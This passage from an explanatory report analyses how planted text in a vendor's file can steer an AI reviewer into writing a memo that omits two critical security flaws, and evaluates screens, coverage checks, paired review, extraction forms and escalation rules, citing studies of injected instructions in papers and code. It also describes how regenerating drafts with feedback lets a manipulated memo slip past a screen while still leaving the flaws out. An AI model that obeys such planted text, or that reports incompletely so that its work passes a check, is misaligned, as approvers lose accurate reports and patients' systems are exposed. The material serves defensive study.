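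Omitting a flaw makes a memo more consistent. If the vendor's sentence had changed only the recommendation, the rule about critical flaws would have stopped the memo. But the memo also omits the flaws, so its flaw count of zero is consistent with its recommendation to approve.

### A second model as critic

In the most expensive memo-only check, a second language model reviews the finished memo for problems. The computing cost is still small. The whole ICLR system, which used five language-model steps to write its suggestions, cost about 50 cents per review. If the second model raises many flags, the time people spend on them costs more than the computing.

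Two conferences have used automated checks of this kind on a large scale. The system at ICLR 2025 read each referee's review along with the paper, then suggested how to make vague or mistaken comments more useful. Before it posted anything, language models ran four tests on the finished feedback:

- It had to suggest an improvement and not merely praise the referee.
- It had to address the referee, not the author.
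- It had to add something to what the referee had already written.
- It had to follow the required format.

Of the 22,467 reviews the organisers randomly selected, 18,946 received feedback and 2,692 needed none. The system posted nothing for the other 829 (3.7%) because the feedback failed the tests even after the system had regenerated it once.

The four tests checked the quality of feedback, so those 829 failures aren't a count of attacks, and manipulated feedback could have passed every test. For example, an author could have hidden text in a paper to make the system discourage criticism. The system worked from text extracted from the PDF, so the hidden text could have reached the models. A specific, polite suggestion that the referee soften a criticism would then have passed all four tests. Thakkar and colleagues also developed each test on no more than five examples, which is few for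 a screen that had to judge about 20,000 items.

AAAI, another large AI conference, used a system built on GPT-5 to write an entire review of each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The organisers labelled these reviews as AI-written and showed them alongside at least two human reviews of each paper.

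The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. This removes the most obvious target for planted text, the verdict, but it also rules out checking whether the verdict agrees with the findings. In a survey, only 13.8% of the responding referees and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. An approver who has one memo and no human reviews would probably rely on it more. Removing the recommendation from the hospital's memo wouldn't help much, because an approver who reads that there are no critical flaws will reach the same conclusion without it.

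Once the AAAI reviews were finished, a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked them. It didn't receive the papers or the original instructions, and nobody told it that an AI system had written the reviews. It looked for missing sections, offensive language, signs of bias and details that would reveal an author's identity. It also rated each review's overall quality and apparent effort.

The researchers then read every review that the critic flagged. They found several papers that broke the anonymity rules and a few with ethical concerns, such as possible violations of software licences. The problems they describe were in the papers themselves, and they report no manipulated reviews. They don't say how many reviews the critic flagged, so the pilot gives no catch rate or false positive rate.

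### What the critic gains and loses without the file

Withholding the file protects the critic from planted text unless the reviewer model carries that text over into the memo. At the hospital, the vendor's sentence about March couldn't persuade the critic that the old flaws didn't matter.

When Teo and colleagues planted text in papers, one review system, AI Reviewer, changed its scores only slightly. They suggest that this may be because the model that writes its final review never received the planted text, and because its review form has a section for limitations. But when they read the reviews, they found that the planted text had strongly influenced every system, including AI Reviewer. Keeping the last model away from the paper may have protected the score but not the findings.

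Without the file, however, the critic cannot know what the memo should contain. The AAAI system lost findings even when nobody was attacking it. To test it, Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers, including 154 that concerned a paper's significance, such as its novelty. The system's significance stage found 53% of these, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. At least 13 errors were therefore lost between the analysis and the final text, and a critic with only the finished review would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

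False statements are easier to catch if they concern something on the public record. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 AAAI reviews through a tool that looks for invented references. The tool confirmed 1,346. The researchers checked the other ten by hand and found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. The hospital could similarly ask the issuer whether a security certificate exists, without opening the vendor's file. It couldn't find the two flaws on page 31 this way unless somebody had already published them.

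An earlier stage at AAAI was a comparison check that examined each draft against the paper for unsupported claims. But the final critic had to judge each review from its text alone, as a memo-only critic at the hospital would judge a memo.

Such a critic might flag the hospital's memo for spending too long on encryption, or for reporting no critical flaws in a 40-page security file. But a careful vendor with a sound product would get the same memo, so a threshold strict enough to stop this one would stop many good ones too. The memo passes at a threshold the hospital could accept.

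### What similar screens catch in computer code

The closest measured result comes from computer code. In *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026), ten language models completed small web programs containing a planted comment that asked for something insecure. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completed programs had a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for ordinary coding tasks without planted comments.

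The researchers then measured how many of the vulnerable programs each of three screens would catch. The first, Bandit, searches code for known insecure constructions. The second, taint analysis, traces whether text typed by a user can reach a dangerous operation. The third was Phi-3, a small language model used as a judge.

| Screen | Caught, all detectors as reference | Caught, leave-one-out reference |
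|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| Phi-3 as judge | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 74.5% |

The two columns differ because the researchers decided which programs were vulnerable by combining the verdicts of five detectors, including the three screens. In the first column, each screen is therefore scored partly against its own verdicts. The leave-one-out reference excludes the screen under test from the detectors used to set the labels, which lowers the results slightly.

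Adding more screens helped less than their separate results might suggest. Phi-3 missed 29.0% of the vulnerable programs. The other two screens together caught about a quarter of those, or 7.4% of all vulnerable programs, while taint analysis alone caught 32.1% of the full set. The programs that Phi-3 missed were evidently harder for the other screens too.

The main weakness of these figures is that detectors, rather than people, decided which programs were vulnerable. Any vulnerability that every detector missed was not counted, which would make the screens look better than they are. Programs that the detectors wrongly labelled as vulnerable could push the rates up or down.

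Munir and colleagues also don't report a false positive rate for the screens. The five detectors together flagged at most 5.1% of ordinary programs, so no single screen can have flagged more than that at the same severity level. But most of the ordinary tasks offered little chance to introduce a security weakness, so the screens might raise more false alarms on sound code that handles users' input.

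The code came from small open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The planted comments stated their purpose plainly, so subtler ones might have produced weaknesses that are harder to spot. But Phi-3 is a weak judge by current standards, and a stronger model might improve on its 71%, as the Claude models outperformed the small guards in the contract study.

For a check that reads only the memo, 71% is probably still too optimistic. A screen can find some security flaws by reading the program alone. For example, a program that passes a user's text straight into a database command is insecure whatever file it came from. The hospital's memo has no such defect, because the same text would be sound if the vendor had no open critical flaws.

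## Checks that compare the memo with its source or with a second memo

The hospital's memo passed every check that used only the memo. Catching the flaws it omitted requires a check that also uses the vendor's file. *Support checking* looks in the file for evidence behind each statement in the memo. *Coverage checking* looks in the memo for the important facts in the file. *Paired review* has a model write a second memo and compares the two.

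### Looking for evidence behind each claim

A support check splits the memo into single claims, so a sentence about encryption and backups becomes two claims. It then searches the file for the passages most relevant to each claim, and a language model assesses whether those passages support it. The AAAI review system checked its drafts in a similar way.

Before the hospital adopted a form, its memo was two pages of prose, mostly about encryption, with a recommendation to approve. Every factual claim in that version is true and backed by the file, so it passes a support check. The check doesn't cover page 31 because none of the memo's claims relate to that page.

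The form changes this, because "open critical flaws: 0" is a false claim that a support check can look up. The result then depends on whether the search for passages about open flaws returns page 31, which contradicts the zero, or the vendor's sentence about March, which appears to support it.

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, built a support check for peer reviews and tested it with five language models. In the simplest test, they took 500 claims directly from research papers, so every claim was true of its paper. The best combination of model and search method accepted 90.4% of the claims and the worst accepted 74.4%. Because the test included no false claims, it measured only false alarms, and a check that approved everything would have scored 100%. Even the best combination would be tiresome at the hospital, because a sound memo with 30 claims would get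 about three flags. If the errors were independent, 95% of such memos would get at least one.

The researchers read 150 of the errors. In 55% of them, the model had the right passage but didn't accept the claim because the passage omitted a small detail, such as an exact count. In 36%, the search had missed the passage. The hospital could avoid many of these false alarms by flagging only claims that a passage contradicts, but the check would then miss an invented certificate that the file never mentions.

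Results were much worse for claims from real reviews. On 300 claims that people had labelled, no model was right more than 38% of the time, even when given the whole paper. The labels explain part of this, because they reflect how the paper's authors responded to each criticism, and the models saw only the paper. The researchers also produced a set of labels from the papers alone. The two sets matched on 175 of 800 claims (22%), close to the 20% or so expected by chance with the same mix of labels. A model could therefore judge a paper perfectly and still score badly. The 175 claims where the labels matched are a fairer test, but the best model, given the whole paper and choosing among four labels, was still right only 54% of the time.

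Support checks have done better on medical summaries. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise five kinds of medical text and had GPT-5-mini score how well the source supported each summary sentence. They used sample documents to set a separate flagging threshold for each kind of text. The check flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The published rates imply that about a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported. GPT-5, a larger model from the same company, supplied most of the labels used to test the check, which may make the check look more accurate than it is. On 46 documents that clinicians labelled, the check still caught 88% of the unsupported sentences.

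Many tests also use much shorter documents than the hospital's. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) notes that the longest document in RAGTruth, a standard benchmark for support checks, has 2,632 tokens. That is about a tenth the length of the vendor's file. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that few long-document datasets have human labels, and warns that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

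### Looking for what the memo leaves out

A coverage check works in the other direction, from the file to the memo. The hospital lists what its review must address. The check then finds the corresponding facts in the file and reports any that are missing from the memo.

The hospital's list might include "every flaw rated critical, with its date, page and any recorded fix". Checking the vendor's file for that entry finds the two flaws on page 31. The memo mentions neither, so the check can flag it without detecting the sentence about March.

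This check depends on the hospital fixing the list before anyone reads the file. If a model decides what the review should cover after reading the file, the vendor's sentence can influence that decision, and the list may omit the flaws. The check would then compare an incomplete memo with a list that has the same gaps and find no difference.

Omissions are common even without an attack. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patient records and found 46 omissions but only 5 invented claims.

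The obvious shortcut is to give a model both the file and the memo and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) tested this on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. They planted one error in each note, removing a fact from 293 notes and adding or altering one in 202 others. They tried eight versions of a model judge, varying what it looked for, how it answered and how many times they asked it. They measured performance with paired AUC, as in the contract study, here comparing each flawed note with its correct version.

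*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) ran a simpler test, in which models had to correct 240 answer keys that had either wrong answers added or right ones removed. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested models on replies from mental-health chatbots. The table shows how each study's models did on the two tasks.

| Study | Added, altered or unsupported content | Omissions |
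|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, clinical notes | Paired AUC of 0.79 to 0.94 | Paired AUC of 0.50 to 0.63 |
| *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, answer keys | 71% to 86% caught | 10% to 15% caught |
| Bedi and colleagues, medical summaries | 83% to 95% caught by flagging 8% to 24% of the summary | 89% to 92% caught by flagging 26% to 72% of the source |
| *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, chatbot replies | 9% caught (GPT models) | All caught, but only 19% of flags correct (o3) |

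In the first two studies, models were far worse at spotting omissions than additions. A paired AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the measure requires the judge to also score a correct version of the note, which the hospital wouldn't have. On single notes, the two judges that reported omissions most often flagged 40% to 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of perfect notes.

The usual explanation is that an altered dose leaves a wrong number to check, while a missing allergy leaves nothing to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports this. The models it tested were poor at identifying text that researchers had removed from a document, but did substantially better when a marker showed where each gap was. An output screen can't add such markers without first finding the gaps.

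The chatbot study is an exception because o3 found every omission, but it did so by flagging very freely. Results also depend on whether the judge reasons before answering. The judges in the table's first row did not, to keep costs down. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the same prompts to a Gemini model that could reason first, the model caught 19% to 21% of the omissions and flagged no more than 4% of perfect notes.

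### Turning the open question into a list

Rewording the instructions and taking several votes barely helped the clinical judges. Giving them a list of facts to look for in the note helped more. In Fox and colleagues' best-documented version, one model call reads the transcript, without the note, and lists about 39 facts. A second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A third looks for each remaining fact in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the perfect notes. A single long prompt with the same steps caught more of the notes with an omission (36.9%) but also flagged more of the perfect ones (6.2%). The researchers settled both flagging rules after seeing results, so both methods might do somewhat worse on new notes.

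Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods had particular trouble when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, a hospital memo could leave the flaws out of its findings but mention "legacy issues" in a paragraph on how the vendor handles patches. A check that looks for any mention might then count the flaws as covered.

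The quality of the list matters a lot. A cruder version of this check listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of perfect notes, because no real note contains that much. Models also disagree about which facts are important. When two models graded the same details, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules it was 0.66, although that comparison used different models and different details. The hospital therefore needs to define "critical" in writing before it asks a model to look for critical flaws.

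A coverage check at an approval gate is practical only if its list is short. In the omission results from Bedi and colleagues, catching about 90% of omissions on the three kinds of long document meant flagging 62% to 72% of the source sentences. At the hospital, that would send the approver back to at least 25 of the 40 pages. The problem seems to come more from the labels than from the detector. In one set of patient records, 61% of all sentences were labeled important and missing, although the summaries were only about 36 sentences long. Even a perfect detector would have had to flag more than half of each record.

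Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician's summary would reflect, and used those predictions to measure importance. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model reports any that the AI-written summary leaves out. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten reported omissions for each of 25 patients. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The method costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

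These percentages cover only the omissions the method reported. The researchers didn't measure how many it missed, and the top 100 contained only about half of the sentences their labels counted as important. They included no decoys among the reported omissions, so it's unclear how readily the clinicians would confirm anything plausible. A hospital with thousands of old memos written by staff could train a similar model. For critical security flaws, a written rule is simpler, and it won't rank a flaw low just because past reviewers never saw one like it.

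Once the hospital has chosen a fact, it still has to test whether the memo covers it. The direct way is to ask a model. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, instead change the fact in the source, keep the summary fixed, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(memo | original file) − ℓ(memo | altered file)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the memo after reading the file. If the hospital changes "critical" to "minor" on page 31, a memo that reports two critical flaws should become less probable, giving a large Δ, while a memo that never mentions the flaws should be almost unaffected.

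The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one covering the chosen fact and one omitting it. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.64 for the best method that didn't alter the source. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities. Subtracting that effect lowered the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.62, so wording probably accounted for much of the signal. The excerpts were at most 3,500 characters long, and the rival methods used small or open models, so a leading model might do better by simply answering the question.

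### Writing a second memo

In paired review, a model writes a second memo, and a program or another model compares its findings and recommendation with those of the first. The second memo can be written from a cleaned copy of the file or by a different reviewer model.

One way to clean a file is to turn its pages into images and run text recognition on them. White text on a white page disappears, so it can affect only the first memo. The vendor's sentence about March is in ordinary black type, so it stays in the cleaned file. Both memos then tend to omit the flaws, and comparing them does not reveal the omission.

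Two memos can also differ by chance. In the invented figures used earlier to define manipulation, the reviewer model omitted the flaws in 9 out of 10 memos when the file contained the vendor's sentence, and in 3 out of 10 when it didn't. If each memo is an independent draw, those rates give the following results.

| Vendor's sentence | Memos disagree about the flaws | Only the second memo lists the flaws |
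|---|---|---|
| In neither version of the file | 42% | 21% |
| In both versions | 18% | 9% |
| In the first version only | 66% | 63% |

When planted text reaches both memos, they agree more often than two memos from an honest file would, so agreement is poor evidence that either memo is sound. Disagreement is also weak evidence of an attack, because a hospital that treated every difference as one would flag 42% of honest files. It could instead flag a file only when the second memo lists flaws that the first omits. That would halve the flags on honest files, and the remaining ones would still be useful because the first memo did leave something out.

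Generating several memos from each version separates attacks from chance much better. Suppose the model writes five memos from the original and five from the cleaned copy, and the hospital flags the file if at least four of the first set omit the flaws and at most two of the second set do. If cleaning removes the vendor's sentence, this rule catches 77% of attacks and flags 2.6% of honest files. If the sentence stays in both versions, the rule catches fewer than 1% of attacks. The check also requires ten memos per file.

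The hospital would have to measure the real rates on files it knows are honest. It should compare memos from each original with memos from its cleaned copy, since two runs on the original would miss the errors that cleaning introduces. For example, text recognition might garble a table and drop a flaw shown there, even if the vendor did nothing to hide it.

Existing measurements give only a rough idea of how much memos vary. When rerun on the same note, the eight clinical judges gave the same verdict 93.2% of the time. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label each sentence five times, and all five labels matched for 63% to 90% of sentences. Both figures come from models answering fixed questions, and a free-form memo has many more ways to differ.

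Both memos also need the same instructions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that GPT-5-mini's ratings of research papers were highly sensitive to the user's instructions. Human reviewers vary a lot too. The paper cites a NeurIPS experiment in which one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that another accepted.

A different reviewer model helps only if it disregards the scope claim. A model that resists planted requests for praise may still accept a scope claim, and models tend to share errors, so the hospital should test a candidate on scope claims before relying on it. The hospital would also need a new baseline, since two models can disagree about an honest file simply because one is stricter.

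An experiment by Teo and colleagues shows that giving a review system two versions of a document isn't enough to ensure that it detects text hidden in one of them. Their system, MLR, received each paper as both page images and text, with planted instructions only in the text. MLR detected the instructions in 8 of 50 papers, though nobody had asked it to compare the versions. An ordinary program could compare the extracted text with text recognised from the page images and report any sentence that appears in only one of them.

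### The checker's own exposure to planted text

A checking model that reads the vendor's file to find the flaws on page 31 also reads the sentence that misled the reviewer model. If the checking model is misled too, it will accept the omission as correct.

The omission studies don't measure this risk, because they used medical texts and meeting transcripts with nothing planted in them. Bedi and colleagues provide a statistical limit on missed errors, but it assumes that new documents resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, which isn't true when a vendor writes a file to influence the review.

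The hospital could measure for itself how much the vendor's sentence sways the checker. It would take one memo that omits the flaws, run the check on it many times with the sentence in the file and many times without it, and see how far the catch rate drops when the sentence is present.

A compromise is to let some models read the file and have another, which never sees it, make the final judgement. AI Reviewer, one of the four systems Teo and colleagues tested, works roughly this way. Several models review the paper, and a *meta-reviewer* combines their reviews without receiving the planted instructions. The researchers thought this design might explain AI Reviewer's small score change. They measured the change on 50 papers, using both the score each system gave and a score GPT-4.1 inferred from the review's wording.

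| Review system | Change in the inferred score | Change in the system's own score |
|---|---|---|
| MLR | +0.70 | +0.26 |
| AI Reviewer | +0.72 | +1.32 |
| AgentReview | +1.68 | +0.43 |
| LLM-Review | +2.42 | Gives no score |

AI Reviewer's small change appears only in the inferred score. Its own score rose from 6.68 to 8.00 out of 10, the largest rise among the three systems that give their own score, so the meta-reviewer is a doubtful explanation. The researchers also didn't run the system with a meta-reviewer that did receive the planted text, which would have tested the idea directly. Their other explanation, the limitations section in AI Reviewer's form, fits better because the planted text didn't target it and GPT-4.1 could draw on it when inferring a score.

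The small average score changes for the other systems are also misleading. MLR's scores moved a lot in both directions, partly because it treated most of the planted text it noticed as serious misconduct. AgentReview's scores mostly fall between 4 and 6 regardless of the paper. The planted text still strongly influenced the reviews from all four systems, and a meta-reviewer sees only such reviews. At the hospital, the meta-reviewer would receive several accounts of the vendor's encryption, none of which mention page 31.

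### Extracting facts into fixed fields

The hospital can let the check read the whole file but limit what any one part of it can affect. A model reads one page at a time and fills in a row for each flaw, with its identifier, severity, discovery date, the date of any fix and the page number. Each field accepts only a number, a date, a short code or a choice from a list. An ordinary program then compares the rows with the memo and flags any critical flaw that has no recorded fix and is missing from the memo.

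The model reads page 31 without seeing the sentence about March, which is on another page. When it reaches that sentence, the form has no field for the vendor's opinion of the scope. The program then applies the hospital's definition of an open flaw. The wording of the question matters as much as the form. "List the open flaws within the scope of the review" would encourage the model to use the vendor's account of the scope, but "list every flaw rated critical, with any fix date" would not.

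Models can extract facts well from honest documents. While building their benchmark, Fox and colleagues recovered 646 of 650 facts that human writers had put into scripted consultations, counting only the 27 of 30 extractions that passed an automated quality check. Models may also lose little accuracy by reading passages separately. Lin and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.825 in the version that scored each sentence on its own and 0.828 in the version that considered the whole record. Neither result comes from a document written to mislead.

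Reading page by page loses legitimate connections between pages. If page 35 truthfully records an April patch for both flaws on page 31, the program has to match the pages by the flaws' identifiers, and it will raise a false alarm if those are missing. The vendor could also move its scope claim next to the flaws on page 31, where the extracting model would read them together. A plain search for the word "critical" would be a useful backup because planted text can't make it skip a match, although a vendor could avoid the word.

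A fixed form can't detect false information in the vendor's file. If the vendor enters a false fix date beside each flaw, the model will copy it, the program will count no open flaws, and the memo will pass. To catch that, the hospital would need evidence from outside the file, such as a test of the software. The check can also miss omissions. If the vendor mentions on page 12 that it will stop supporting the product next year and the memo leaves this out, the check will miss it if the form has no field for support dates.

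If the reviewer model writes its memo from the same rows that the check uses, an extraction error will affect both. Extracting the rows separately for the check reduces this risk, though two runs of the same model may still miss the same flaw.

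## What to do with a flagged memo

A coverage check has flagged the hospital's memo for omitting the two flaws on page 31. Someone has to decide what the approver sees, and there are four obvious responses.

| Response | Main cost | What the approver learns | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the memo and have a person read the file unaided | Hours of reading | Whatever the reader finds, in the vendor's own words | The hospital loses time and, at least for a while, a sound memo |
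| Show the memo with the suspect passage marked | Minutes of checking | What the screen objected to and where to look | The approver may distrust a correct finding |
| Send the memo and the file to a specialist | Expert time and a queue | The specialist's judgement | The decision comes late |
| Generate a new memo | A little computing | Nothing, unless the flag stays attached | Usually no harm |

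The last response looks the most attractive in the table, but it is also the most likely to let a manipulated memo through.

### Reading the file without the memo

In the earlier example of 10,000 vendor files, the output screen flagged 208 memos, of which 10 were manipulated. If a file takes two hours to read, withholding all 208 memos means 416 hours of reading, or about 42 hours for each manipulated memo caught. That is a lot of time, but the hospitals would still save the reading time on the other 98% of files.

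The reader sees page 31 and the vendor's sentence about March, and can object to the sentence. But people skim long files too, and might believe the vendor. It would help to tell the reader which topic the flag concerned, such as open critical flaws, without showing the memo's conclusions.

Once the reader has written down what they found, the hospital can release the memo and compare it with the reader's findings. The comparison shows anything the reader missed and gives some evidence about whether the flag was right.

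### Marking the passage

A warning on the memo takes much less effort, and it can have a large effect when it is accurate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Their interface also tagged each manipulative reply, and they could open a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the motive explained.

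Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's direction on average, and those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

A memo screen is unlikely to do as well. The highlights came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which no hospital would have. When Smith and colleagues used a language model as the detector instead, it barely agreed with two human annotators (agreement scores of 0.01 to 0.11, close to chance), who agreed only moderately with each other. The chatbot was manipulative in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to good advice that is wrongly flagged. And since the comparison group saw no warning, the general notice may have caused much of the effect without the highlighting.

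Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested warnings on good advice as well as bad. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and a second saw it with a sentence asking them to verify it. A third saw it with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

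The table covers the logic questions, where the advice was right half the time. It includes only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Switched to correct advice | Didn't follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With improbable words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

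All three changes made people better at resisting wrong advice. Highlighting and implied answers may also have made them ignore more correct advice, although those differences could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between useful and harmful reliance, and only on the logic questions. With highlighting, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly.

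The study by Bo and colleagues does not show that the hospital should put a disclaimer on every memo. Participants saw the disclaimer four times, while an approver might see one every day for years. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

Highlighting marks improbable words, which aren't necessarily wrong, so its weak results are only limited evidence against other kinds of warning. A warning that points to evidence in the vendor's file gives the approver something to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers.

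When a memo leaves out a flaw, there is no passage to mark, so the hospital's warning should appear beside the field that gives the number of open critical flaws. It could read, "The file lists two critical flaws on page 31. This memo reports none." The approver can check that in a minute, so a mistaken flag wastes little time. A warning that the memo "may be manipulated" makes the approver suspicious of the whole memo without identifying what to check.

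Further detail can stay hidden until the reader clicks for it. In 12 interviews that Smith and colleagues held while designing their interface, people rarely used a side panel listing every tactic and preferred short tags next to the text.

### Sending the memo to a specialist

Research on handing cases to people started with selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that learning to defer extends this by sending the declined cases to an outside expert and training the model together with the rule that decides which cases to send.

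*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison between the cost of acting on an error and the cost of a person's time. For a flagged memo, sending it to a specialist is worthwhile if

share of flags that are correct × cost of a missed attack > cost of the specialist's time

Suppose a specialist needs two hours to check each flagged memo. If 5% of flags are correct, checking them is worthwhile only if catching an attack is worth more than 40 hours of the specialist's time. If a third are correct, the threshold falls to about six hours. The real threshold is higher, because these figures assume that the specialist always spots the manipulation and that the approver never would. Missing two critical flaws in a hospital network would probably still do enough harm to justify the checks.

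The hospital shouldn't let the reviewer model decide whether someone should check its work. *Act or Escalate?* found that language models were poorly calibrated and inconsistent about when to involve a person, and that they varied substantially between models. Any text planted in the vendor's file would also be in the model's input when it made the decision, and could influence it. A fixed rule in ordinary code avoids both problems.

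Much of the routing research is poorly suited to manipulation because it escalates cases where the model is uncertain. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that passes hard questions from a small model to a larger one, and then to a human expert. The system did better than a single model on three sets of exam-style questions, but not on a fourth set of medical questions. But planted text can make a model confidently wrong. A reviewer model that has excluded everything before March may assign a high probability to "open critical flaws: 0". The flag from the output screen is therefore a better reason to involve a specialist than the reviewer model's own uncertainty.

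*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a more directly useful design from content moderation. One model labels each post yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second model, trained to predict the first one's errors, then selects the posts that need human review.

The hospital could use the same distinction to choose its specialist. A security engineer should look at doubts about whether a patch closed the flaws. Whoever sets the hospital's review policy should decide whether findings from before March belong in the review, since an engineer has no special authority on that question.

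### Why regenerating until the screen passes is dangerous

A pipeline can react to a flag by discarding the draft and asking for another. Suppose the screen catches each draft of a manipulated memo independently with probability c. The chance that one passes within T attempts is

1 − c^T

| Chance of catching each draft | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 94% | 98% |
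| 50% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 27% |

With three attempts, a screen that catches half of manipulated drafts lets seven out of eight manipulated memos through.

Retries can mislead a manager who watches only the share of flags that are correct. In the hospitals' example, if the pipeline retries once and reports only the memos that fail twice, the 198 false alarms fall to about four, and the 10 catches fall to two or three. The share of correct flags rises from 5% to nearly 40%, even though the screen has lost about three-quarters of its catches. The hospital should therefore measure its marginal catch rate with the retries switched on.

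A retry sometimes produces an honest memo because new drafts aren't always manipulated, but a draft that passes the screen may still omit the flaws. In the invented figures used earlier, nine out of ten drafts omitted the flaws when the vendor's sentence was in the file. Suppose the screen catches half of those drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. If the pipeline retries until a draft passes, 82% of the memos it delivers from such files omit the flaws. Without retries, the approver receives an incomplete memo for 45% of these files, and the screen flags an incomplete memo for another 45%, so a person can act on it.

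### When drafts are not independent

The formula assumes that the screen's results on different drafts are independent, but all the drafts come from the same file and usually from the same model. If the screen catches every draft for half the attacks and none for the other half, 50% of attacks get through however many attempts the pipeline allows. If it catches 90% of drafts for half the attacks and 10% for the rest, the average catch rate is still 50%, but 59% of attacks get through within two attempts and 63.5% within three, compared with 75% and 87.5% under the formula.

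Many developers would naturally tell the model why its draft failed, but this feedback can let more manipulated memos through than the formula suggests. If the model is told that its memo was flagged for telling the approver to skip the annexes, it can delete that sentence to pass the screen and still leave out the flaws. If the catch rate drops from 50% on the first draft to 20% on the second and 10% on the third, 99% of manipulated memos get through by the third draft.

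Even an unchanged memo might pass on a second try, because a screen that uses a language model can be inconsistent, as the clinical judges sometimes were.

A flag should therefore persist across drafts, because it is evidence about the vendor's file as well as the draft, and the file hasn't changed. In the hospitals' example, 4.8% of flagged memos are manipulated. If the second draft passes and the drafts are independent, the chance that the file is manipulative falls only to 3.7%, compared with 0.3% for a file whose first draft passed. A pipeline that deletes the flag after a successful retry makes these two files look identical, although the flagged one is about 12 times as likely to be an attack.

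### What drug laboratories do about failed tests

Drug makers face a similar temptation to retest when a sample fails a quality test. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US drug regulator, describes firms that repeated a test until the sample passed and then disregarded the failures. It condemns this practice, which it calls "testing into compliance", as unscientific.

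Under the guidance, a laboratory sets the maximum number of retests in advance and doesn't change it in response to the results. Often a second, equally experienced analyst should do the retesting. If an investigation finds no laboratory error, the failed result stays on the record next to the passing ones, and whoever decides on the batch considers all the results.

The guidance also explains why an average can mislead. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of its stated strength. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. Both averages pass, but the first set tends to confirm the failure, while the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable. Similarly, an approver who hears only that "two out of three drafts passed" lacks the detail needed to interpret the result.

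Retests can still outweigh a failure. The guidance gives the example of one result just below the limit, followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. After a full investigation that found nothing wrong, the firm might release the batch.

The comparison with memos is inexact because a retest measures the same material again, while a new draft is more like a new batch made from the same suspect ingredients. This difference is a reason to be stricter with memos.

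Regenerating a memo is useful when the hospital changes the suspected cause of the problem, for example by removing the vendor's sentence before rerunning the reviewer model. The hospital should show the old and new drafts together and limit the number of attempts. The ICLR 2025 feedback system allowed one retry. If the last attempt fails, a person has to take over, because the hospital still owes the vendor an answer.

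### Rules for display, failure and records

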